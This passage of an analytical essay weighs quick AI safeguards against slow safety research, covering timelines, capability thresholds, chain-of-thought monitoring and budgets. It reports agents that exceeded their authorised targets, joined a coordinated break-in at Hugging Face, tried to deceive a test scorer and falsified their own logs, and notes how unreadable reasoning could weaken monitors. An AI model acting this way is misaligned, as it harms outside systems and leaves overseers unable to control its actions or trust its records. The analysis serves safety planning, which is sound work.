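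A hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the breach. By simple division, seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack would still have joined, and one determined agent can do a lot of damage. But METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, and that most joined after finding messages from others. With only a few willing participants, the group might never have formed, in which case the reduction would have helped more than the simple division implies.

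OpenAI had left these safeguards off because restricting a model makes a test of its most dangerous capabilities less informative. But a developer could keep the classifiers that block cyberattacks off, as the test requires, and still leave on the monitors that watch for attacks on anything outside the test.

OpenAI could also have set aside the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Setting them aside would have taken an afternoon, but unsolved tasks show whether a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, so this is a better emergency measure than a permanent one.

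OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken. In another OpenAI test based on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but if the test had 100 cases, Astra's true rate could still be up to about 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

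### What monitoring costs, and how long it may work

Before the breach, OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought of many of its models, mostly when they wrote code for its staff or went through major training runs. Those monitors weren't running during the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and for every use of Astra that involves tools.

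The new system works in stages, like the filters that Anthropic and Google put around their models. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat a safeguard.

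OpenAI estimates that this uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot. Anthropic's latest filter adds less than 1%, by the rough calculation given earlier. The difference is probably due to the investigators, which may have to read all of an agent's extremely long session. With a fixed number of chips, monitoring everything at OpenAI's rate leaves five sixths of them for the work itself. Monitoring adds a smaller share to a training run. If 60% of the run's computing power goes on generating the model's attempts and the rest on updating its weights, monitoring the attempts adds 12%.

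A developer can't buy that many chips at short notice, but it can take them from other work. Monitoring is therefore fairly quick to put in place if the company has already built the system, but slow otherwise.

OpenAI says its present monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The actual alert came eight days after the break-in began. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the test's automatic scorer. But it also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI tuned the monitors for its review of past runs to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody did on June 27.

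The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. But when a monitor relies on a record the agent could alter, its reliability depends on how well that record is protected. This is another reason to read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

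OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. This advantage lasts only while models write their reasoning in a way that people and monitors can follow. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that Astra does more of its thinking beyond human oversight. Denser internal reasoning can make a model faster and more capable, so other developers have a commercial reason to do the same. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives the limitations of monitoring as one reason to read the model's alignment results with care.

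Shah was more optimistic when he spoke to Wiblin in December 2025. Many people worry that chain-of-thought monitoring could stop working within a year or two, but his median estimate was that it would last around four to five years. He also expected DeepMind to rely on control, with monitoring as a main part of it, in its medium-term argument that Gemini is safe to use inside the company. Astra, which appeared nine months after he spoke, was a move in the direction the pessimists expected, though one model from one company doesn't refute a forecast about the whole field.

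OpenAI's first-stage classifiers could still work if the model's reasoning became unreadable, because they use its internal activity rather than what it writes. But the investigators that examine what the classifiers flag would then have to judge mostly from the model's actions, which can look harmless one by one in a long session.

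## Whether warning comes early enough to switch measures on

A monitor can catch a model only once it has begun to misbehave. To get an earlier warning, developers test new models for dangerous abilities and decide beforehand which safeguards each ability would require. A safeguard will be ready in time only if the gap between the warning and the danger is longer than the time needed to put the safeguard in place.

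### Capability thresholds and the measures tied to them

A developer writes these decisions down in a safety framework. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. A framework lists the abilities that would be dangerous, the tests for them, and the measures the company will apply at each threshold. Karnofsky called the general form an if-then commitment, in which the company must have Y in place if a model can do X.

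In early 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training them to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction. The next level, ASL-3, was meant to hold against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic required it for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model it couldn't yet show to be well below that threshold. The second condition matters because the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

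Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the capability threshold that it didn't need Anthropic's stronger protections, called ASL-3. But it had improved on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and after the launch Anthropic decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections whether or not the company had shown they were necessary. It released Claude Opus 4 with them on May 22, still unsure whether the model needed them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected them to have faults that only use would reveal.

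The two launches were about three months apart, so the lead time was at most about three months. That is short for a package with more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic managed it because much of the work was already done. Its researchers had published the classifier design and the method for retraining filters after a jailbreak. Outside auditors had reviewed a first draft of the security controls. Before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers in tests on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By then 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related areas, just above the 5% minimum its policy had anticipated.

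One of the new controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second (both invented figures), a thief who has already broken in needs more than two days to copy them out, so security staff have that long to notice. Setting the limit is quick, but a company first has to find out which data leaves its systems for legitimate reasons. Anthropic called its own version of the control preliminary.

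Anthropic could also remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By then they would have used some computing power and blocked some harmless requests. When a false alarm does so little harm, a developer can act on weak evidence. This is harder with a measure like filtering pretraining data, where a false alarm wastes a whole training run.

The early activation was narrower than its name suggests because the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to strengthen them against newly discovered jailbreaks within "days to weeks", depending on the threat. The hospital example allows a day and a half for a new filter, which is at the optimistic end of that range.

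OpenAI also assigns risk ratings before it is sure a model warrants them. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 the company treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first it had launched at that level. In August it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra, and it had to pause some of its work on Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, had built its ASL-3 safeguards by the time Opus 4 was ready. A developer that has no measure prepared when a model may have reached a threshold can do little except stop.

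### A threshold that is hard to see

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met another of its thresholds, which concerns AI speeding up AI research. The line is roughly the point at which two years of progress take one. By then, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened in its own AI development. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

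The months before the declaration show how uncertain such a warning can be. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about this risk. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was not very informative, and it overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before AI could do the research alone. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

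METR then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main public evidence is a capability index, on which Anthropic's models had gained 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

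In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, though the company wasn't certain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

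With a best estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, whether a company acts at a threshold of 2 depends largely on the burden of proof it sets. A company that acts once its best estimate reaches 2 would still be waiting. One that acts as soon as it can't exclude 2 would already have acted. If a company waits until the whole interval is above 2, the true figure may be far higher by then. Anthropic's rule for ASL-3 was of the second, cautious kind. Its November decision was also cautious, because the company didn't wait for a finished model to show the effect.

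Three weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and would move more than 100 others. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. A developer should respond to a warning this way, but the delay also suggests that the threshold was reached before the preparations were finished.

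People outside the company get warning even later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes much of the speed-up to three internal models that were trained between July and October and had not been released when METR published. A government that planned its measures around public models would have based them on older models.

### How far below the danger the alarm has to sound

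The margin a developer needs depends on how fast AI is improving, and the most familiar measure of that is METR's time horizon. It is the length of a software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later readings by Anthropic and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, are closer to four months. If the trend continues:

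growth during the lead time = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

alert level = danger level / growth

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches 100 hours. The number is invented, but a developer could use it with the growth rates to work out what to look for in its tests.

| Lead time | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Alert level | Growth, doubling every 89 days | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
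| Two weeks | 1.08 times | 92 hours | 1.12 times | 90 hours |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 35 hours | 4.1 times | 24 hours |
| Three years | 512 times | 12 minutes | about 5,100 times | 71 seconds |

A developer can wait until the model is nearly dangerous before starting a measure that takes two weeks, but at the slower rate, it has to start a three-year measure when models can manage a 12-minute task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Work on a three-year measure would have had to start between those dates, and few companies would have started an expensive project because a model could manage a 12-minute task.

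The table assumes continuous testing. A developer that tests every three months may not learn that the alert level has been crossed until almost three months later. Adding three months to a two-week lead time raises the growth over that period from 1.08 to 1.8 times, so the alert level for the quick measure has to be 55 hours instead of 92. Testing more often would then help far more than making the measure faster.

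Measurement error also needs a margin, possibly the largest. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66. The top of that range is 5.5 times the estimate, or nearly ten months of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR has since said that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 in the spring. Even the 24-hour alert level in the table is therefore above what the test can reliably measure, and the newest models probably are too.

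Task length is also only a proxy for danger. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a program scores them, no other agents take part, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the tasks cover only software and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. The time horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate.

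These are good objections to using the graph to forecast when AI will replace engineers. They apply less to cyberattacks, where a program can often check whether an attempt worked and an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time, unless an early failure exposes the attacker. The graph is a weaker proxy for biological weapons risk, because nobody knows how well the length of a coding task tracks the ability to guide laboratory work, which Anthropic tests directly.

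### Whether ability grows smoothly enough

All of these margins assume that ability keeps rising at something like its recent rate. DeepMind's plan rests on a related assumption, approximate continuity.

The best evidence that AI capabilities are improving steadily is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The top score was 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, which is close to the rate of about 16 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

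Other capability measures rose much more abruptly. OpenAI's cyber rating went from High to Critical in about seven months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best score of 0.5% among the leading models. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by July 24, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3 with the foundation's standard software around it.

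Neither example contradicts the index. A rating scale with few levels turns any steady rise into a jump, and a test that requires many correct moves in a row can do the same. On a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 77% of the time finishes 0.5% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67%. Improving per-step accuracy by about a quarter therefore raises the score more than a hundredfold.

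Even if general capability improves gradually, a developer who relies on that for warning can be caught out, because many dangerous abilities are all-or-nothing. An intrusion that needs 20 steps fails if any one of them fails. General capability could rise as steadily as Epoch's index while a model goes from almost never breaking into a well-defended network to usually succeeding within two or three releases. Developers can get earlier warning by testing each step separately and tracking the success rates, but they have to know what the steps are. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its case on misalignment is limited because relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

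Anthropic's acceleration is harder to reconcile with Epoch's steady trend. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025, the baseline period, may have been unusually slow.

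Even if the 1.9 figure is right, it describes a steeper trend, not a jump. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, and guesses that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from AI doing research. That is consistent with approximate continuity, which DeepMind defines relative to inputs such as research effort. But the faster pace shrinks safety margins. A developer that set its alert level to leave six months at the old pace would have about three at the new one, and would have seen nothing unusual in the growth of its training runs.

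### Plans and security prepared in advance

A developer can save some of that time by deciding how it will respond before a warning comes. Zhang and colleagues' paper, first circulated in November 2025, shows how this could work in China, whose national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese emergency law divides a response into four phases. A safety framework covers most of the first two, prevention and early warning, because the company sets its thresholds and measures, then tests its models at regular intervals.

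For the third phase, response, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company prepare before an incident by deciding who may suspend a model, vetting outside experts it could call on, and agreeing with its computing suppliers on how to cut off hardware that a runaway system is using. For the last phase, recovery, they recommend investigations that don't assign blame and exercises in which staff rehearse past incidents and near misses.

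This planning mostly shortens the time it takes to decide on a response. It would have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when staff saw the alert and let the test run. It does little to help a company notice a problem sooner. The same is true of most of the legal deadlines that Zhang and colleagues list, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

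The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more useful rule for lead times. Developers must define at least one level of risk above any that their current models reach, and estimate when their models will reach it. If the estimate is honest, developers can use it to decide when to start building safeguards.

Developers would have to start earliest on protecting the weights. ASL-3 security doesn't cover state hackers or well-placed insiders, and once a model can do much of the work of AI research, states will have reason to try their hardest to steal its weights. Defending against that is expensive and slows research, so a company has little reason to do it years ahead. As a compromise, some AI safety researchers propose that developers build the ability to adopt extreme security within a few months, and adopt it only when they need it.

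The developer should finish the physical work first, because nobody can shorten the time that guards, buildings and isolated networks take, while AI may soon do much of the software work. Suppose rebuilding a data centre takes 21 months, everything else takes three, and the horizon doubles every four months. A company starting from nothing would need to begin when the horizon is a 64th of the dangerous level. If the data centre were already rebuilt, the company could wait until the horizon is about 60% of that level.

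Anthropic describes its limits on outgoing data partly as preparation for perhaps having to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. But a company won't know whether three months is realistic until it has tried. OpenAI thought it had stopped using its research model in July, but found one more copy four days later.

### Which forecasts would change the choice

How much of this is worth building now depends on when very capable AI arrives, and forecasts still differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end. Its scenario *AI 2027* has AI taking over AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz thinks that METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario, and that a simple extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI can improve itself without people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people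 with a record of accurate predictions), published much later dates in June 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law and therapy. AI that only automates AI research would come sooner, and a developer needs its safeguards in place by then. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The specialists have underestimated progress too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

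For choosing measures, the median forecast matters less than the chance that AI becomes dangerous before a particular measure is ready. A three-year project begun in December 2026 finishes at the end of 2029. That is too late to help in AI Futures' scenario, unless somebody delays AI. A developer who expects that scenario should put its effort into filters, monitors, access controls and whatever security it can finish in a year. If AI becomes dangerous in 2032 instead, the three-year project finishes with time to spare. A change in the forecast from 2027 to 2032 therefore gives a developer reason to fund a whole class of work. A change from 2050 to 2040 gives it no reason to do anything differently this year, because the project would be finished well before either date.

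Evidence about real work inside the companies is most likely to settle that nearer question. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks there than the benchmarks imply. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's graph would predict. He had almost no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

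## What is lost by putting quick measures first

A researcher who spends this year improving a monitor can't also spend it on formal verification. If AI becomes dangerous in 2028, little is lost, because the verification work wouldn't have been ready. But if it becomes dangerous in 2038, a developer may have built many monitors for models it has since retired and still have no good way to tell whether a system more capable than its testers is safe.

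### How likely short timelines have to be

The earlier comparison of a quick measure with a slow project assumed that the quick measure works equally well whenever AGI arrives. That is generous, since a filter designed around today's models will probably do less against later ones. A slightly fuller version lets its effect depend on the date. Let *p* be the chance of short timelines. The quick measure cuts the risk by *a* if timelines are short and by *b* if they are long. Slow research cuts it by nothing if timelines are short and by *c* if they are long. Then:

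expected cut from the quick measure = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

expected cut from slow research = (1 − *p*) · *c*

quick measure wins when *p* · *a* > (1 − *p*) · (*c* − *b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.10, so the quick measure loses half its effect if AI comes late. If slow research would halve the risk (*c* = 0.50), a developer who can fund only one should choose the quick measure only if *p* is above two thirds. If *c* is 0.30, the break-even value of *p* is one half.

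In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. Transformative AI here loosely means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. If *p* is 0.2, the quick measure cuts the risk by 0.12 on average, and slow research cuts it by 0.40 or 0.24, depending on *c*.

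Ord makes the same point using the example of a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. A one-in-five chance of being too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. In his view, governments do too little to hedge against AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI safety may have gone from hedging to betting on it.

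The calculation leaves out one large point in favour of urgent work, which is that few people will ever get to do it. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starts from problems whose difficulty nobody knows. He assumes that the chance of solving such a problem rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so an extra year of work is worth less the more work other people will do. If AI comes soon, the total will be small and each year of work will count for more. In his first model:

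value of soon work / value of later work = likelihood ratio × relevance ratio × resources ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that AI comes soon divided by the chance that it comes later. The relevance ratio compares how well people today can aim their work at each case, and the resources ratio is how many times more work the later problem will receive in total. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for these ratios. Their product implies that work on AI that comes soon is about 3.3 times as valuable as work on AI that comes later, even though the researchers thought AI was much less likely to come soon.

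His second model assumes that work done now attracts more work, so that both fields keep growing exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much more work people have already done on the later problem. The median estimate was three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so later work is about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models. The estimates varied a lot. If the lowest estimate of the resources ratio, 1.4, replaces the median of 10, later work is also more valuable in the first model, by about two to one.

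He used "soon" to mean within two decades of 2015, or by 2035, so a verification project that finishes in 2031 counts as "soon" work. His argument therefore supports working on AI that arrives in the 2030s rather than the 2060s, but it doesn't help much in choosing between building a filter and starting a five-year project.

### Dividing the budget

Diminishing returns also mean that a developer shouldn't spend its whole budget on whichever kind of work has the higher expected value. The first few engineers working on a monitor catch the obvious misbehaviour, and the fiftieth may add very little. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the expected value of that kind of work divided by what people have already spent on it. The best budget makes the next dollar equally valuable for both kinds of work, so it divides the money in proportion to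 their expected values. With *p* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.50, the expected values are 0.12 for quick measures and 0.40 for the other work, so quick measures get 0.12 / 0.52, or 23%, of the money.

| Chance of short timelines | Share for quick measures if *c* = 0.50 | Share for quick measures if *c* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 33% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 75% |

Even when *p* is 80%, the best split gives at least a quarter of the money to slow research. At 20%, quick measures still get a substantial share, although they do much worse than slow research if only one can be funded. The best split changes gradually with *p*, so a developer who is unsure about *p* risks less by funding both than by choosing one.

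These shares apply to everyone's combined spending. If developers, governments and charities already spend 70% of the money on quick measures when the right share is 23%, the next dollar is worth nearly eight times as much in slow research as in quick measures. DeepMind can reasonably concentrate on measures for its own pipeline, which nobody else can install, as long as somebody else pays for the slow work, but that work won't get done if every developer relies on others to fund it.

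Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that avoiding an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition in 2027 is more likely to leave a handful of people with most of the power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

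Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage that. Donors probably can't, because new projects couldn't absorb tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. Detailed plans built on techniques that are ready now are most valuable if AI comes early, but some work for later dates would suffer if it were put off. So would work on problems other than takeover, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, where Forethought finds the most to gain if AI is more than ten years away.

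Funders worried that quick measures are taking money from slow research could also spend more now and pay for both. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how fast funders should spend, and concludes that they should probably spend more now. If the median date for AGI is 2030 and the safety problem is fairly easy, the best schedule does 37.6% better than spending at a constant rate. For a hard problem and a median date of 2050, the gain is only 1.55%. The model handles other people's research poorly, which matters most for the later dates.

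### Research that AI might finish

The break-even formula gives slow research no value if timelines are short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputes this. It argues that people could hand an unfinished line of research to capable AI systems, which might very quickly turn it into something usable. The better people already understand the problem, the better they can direct that work and judge the results. Without unfinished theory to hand over, they would have to rely much more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The argument applies especially to agent foundations, which has no short-term use that would otherwise justify it.

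If slow research cuts the risk by *d* when timelines are short, the condition becomes:

quick measure wins when *p* · (*a* − *d*) > (1 − *p*) · (*c* − *b*)

One commenter on the essay thinks short timelines reduce the usefulness of such research by about a factor of ten. With *c* at 0.50, that makes *d* 0.05, and the break-even probability rises only from 67% to 73%. If *d* reached 0.20, the same as *a*, the quick measure would never be the better choice. AI would therefore have to recover a large part of the value of unfinished research to change the choice much.

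Other commenters doubt that it would. People would have to trust the AI they handed the work to, and a flawed theory could send it in the wrong direction. The companies with the most computing power would also have to want the research done. One reply was that outside researchers could use publicly available models, but a company that had automated its own research might keep most of its computing power for itself.

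AI systems that do research could also make slow research by people *less* worth funding today. If AI would produce the same theory in 2032 anyway, the work that people do now adds less. For example, if today's work contributes only 0.20 of the 0.50, the break-even probability falls from two thirds to one third.

Shah leans this way, at least for the kind of alignment research that DeepMind mostly does. He told Wiblin that this research looks very similar to capabilities research, so AI that greatly speeds up one should be able to speed up the other if the company is willing to devote the computing power to it. He thinks it is much more efficient to work on what people can do today and adapt when such AI arrives. This argument is weaker against agent foundations, which looks much less like ordinary machine-learning research.

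He doesn't expect governance to speed up in the same way. It takes different skills, and the people who work on it may be less eager to use AI than capabilities researchers are. Finding ways to speed it up is one of two things he would consider working on if he had to change careers. If he is right, time taken from work on laws and international agreements is harder to make up later than time taken from technical research.

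### Measures for systems that no longer exist

A quick measure's value if AI comes late depends on *b* and could be close to zero. Linear probes and chain-of-thought monitors, for example, may not work on later models. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, nobody had large language models or the transformer design behind them. He expects technology to change about as much again by 2035, possibly with different companies in the lead. He advises people who take late arrival dates seriously to be less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to today's world.

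Switching from quick work to slow work is often easier than the reverse. Delaney calls this option value in *What timelines to act on*, because if AI turns out to be further away, there will be time to make a new plan. He suggests acting as though AI will arrive around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, somewhat earlier than the median. But switching later delays projects whose steps have to follow one another. A research field with five years of such steps ahead of it will finish two years late if it starts two years late, however many people join. Ord called this problem serial depth in an earlier paper on the timing of work against existential risk.

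Quick measures can also protect slow research, which is useful only if no catastrophe happens before it is ready. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe during the wait, and quick measures halve it. The chance that the research is ready before a catastrophe then rises from 60% to 80%, which raises the research's expected value by a third. If the initial risk is only 10%, halving it raises the expected value by about 6%. This is a good reason to fund some quick measures first, particularly if the next few years look dangerous.

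Quick measures also produce evidence. OpenAI used the misbehaviour of its long-running internal model to create new tests, and researchers working only on theory would not have learned about those failures. Forethought adds that people who start with urgent problems form a research community that can later move to other problems.

A quick measure that appears to work may reassure people too much. Suppose a monitor cuts the risk from each use of a model by 20%, and managers respond by letting staff use the model 25% more. The total risk is then the same as before they installed the monitor (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If they expand the model's use any further, installing the monitor will have increased the total risk. Evidence from the monitor could correct this, but only if somebody acts on it.

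### Precautions that look foolish later

Some measures are quick to impose and unpleasant to live with. Jack Clark, in *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), separates "no regret" actions, which are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, from actions that people may regret if it arrives late. His first group includes independent testing organisations, better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and more investment in security at AI companies. He thought these were almost certainly not enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. (Somebody who wants to delay AI wouldn't agree that building more chip factories carries no regret.)

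The second group includes security strict enough to make work at an AI company miserable. If AI is still far off, that slows research, and companies may eventually tire of strict security and abandon it. Mandatory testing by outsiders before release also adds friction, and Clark saw the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, as a preview of the backlash. His last example is dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. These might persuade politicians, but they might also give someone the idea, and if the misuse never happens, the same politicians may ignore the next warning.

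A backlash can change whether a precaution is worth taking, even when the precaution itself is only a small burden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the burden equals 1 unit of harm and the precaution prevents 10 units if AI comes early. It is then worth taking if the chance of early AI, *p*, is above 10%. Now suppose that if AI comes late, a backlash does another 3 units of harm. The precaution is then worth taking only if 10*p* is greater than 1 + 3(1 − *p*), or *p* is above about 31%. At Ord's figure of one in five, the precaution is worth taking without the backlash but not with it.

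A developer can reduce this loss by making precautions easy to reverse and saying beforehand what would lead it to lift them, as Anthropic did when it put ASL-3 protections on a model that might not have needed them. Cotton-Barratt, however, expected the fear of looking silly to result in too little work on scenarios where AI comes early. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, the people who prepare for that will seem to have wasted their time in most of the other 99% of cases, and few people will volunteer twenty years of their lives for that. Eleven years later, the leading companies themselves warn that AI may come soon, and Ord's worry that safety researchers now bet too heavily on early dates seems more relevant.

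Clark's employer has since become more willing to risk regret. The law that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would go well beyond mandatory testing.

### What specialists would fund

For *Expert Survey* (2025), the think tank IAPS asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of technical research areas in AI reliability and security. Each specialist rated only some of the 105 areas. An area's "promise" is its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score, with a maximum of 25.

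Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Practical evaluation and monitoring generally ranked higher than theoretical work. Research on how AI agents interact also ranked highly, more than a year before hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The exact order means little, because so few people rated each area. Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70 from nine raters, and evaluations of cyber capabilities scored 19.13 from four. If one of those four had given cyber evaluations one more point for importance, they would have scored 20.19, above monitoring. The general preference for practical work is better supported, since it appears across many areas.

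The scoring also favours quick work to some extent. An area that everyone rates as vital (5 for importance) but very hard (2 for tractability) gets 10 points, about half the score of the leading areas. That may be fair for ranking projects that have to produce results soon. But the score doesn't include how much money an area already gets, so a funder can't use it to tell where the next dollar would do the most good. Under the logarithmic rule, a theoretical area with half the promise of monitoring would still be a better use of that dollar if it received less than half as much money as monitoring.

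Shah would probably rank some of this differently. In his interview with Wiblin, he argued that people in AI safety put too much emphasis on testing models before release, and that the drawbacks of this testing outweigh its benefits. He makes an exception for tests of whether a model tends to misbehave. He would rather people in AI safety build up expert oversight of the companies.

### A few changes at a time

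Better evaluations and monitors help only if a company has room to use them, and Shah's team already has more good ideas than it can put into Gemini. Suppose a release has room for three safety changes and the team has twelve ready. An engineer who makes room for a fourth gets another safeguard into use, while a researcher who thinks of a thirteenth improves that release only if the new idea is better than one of the three.

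In that situation, a company could move some researchers to slow projects and give up very little. It can't easily spare the engineers who get changes into releases, or the room for those changes in each release. But slow research will eventually need the same engineers and room if it produces anything that changes the model.

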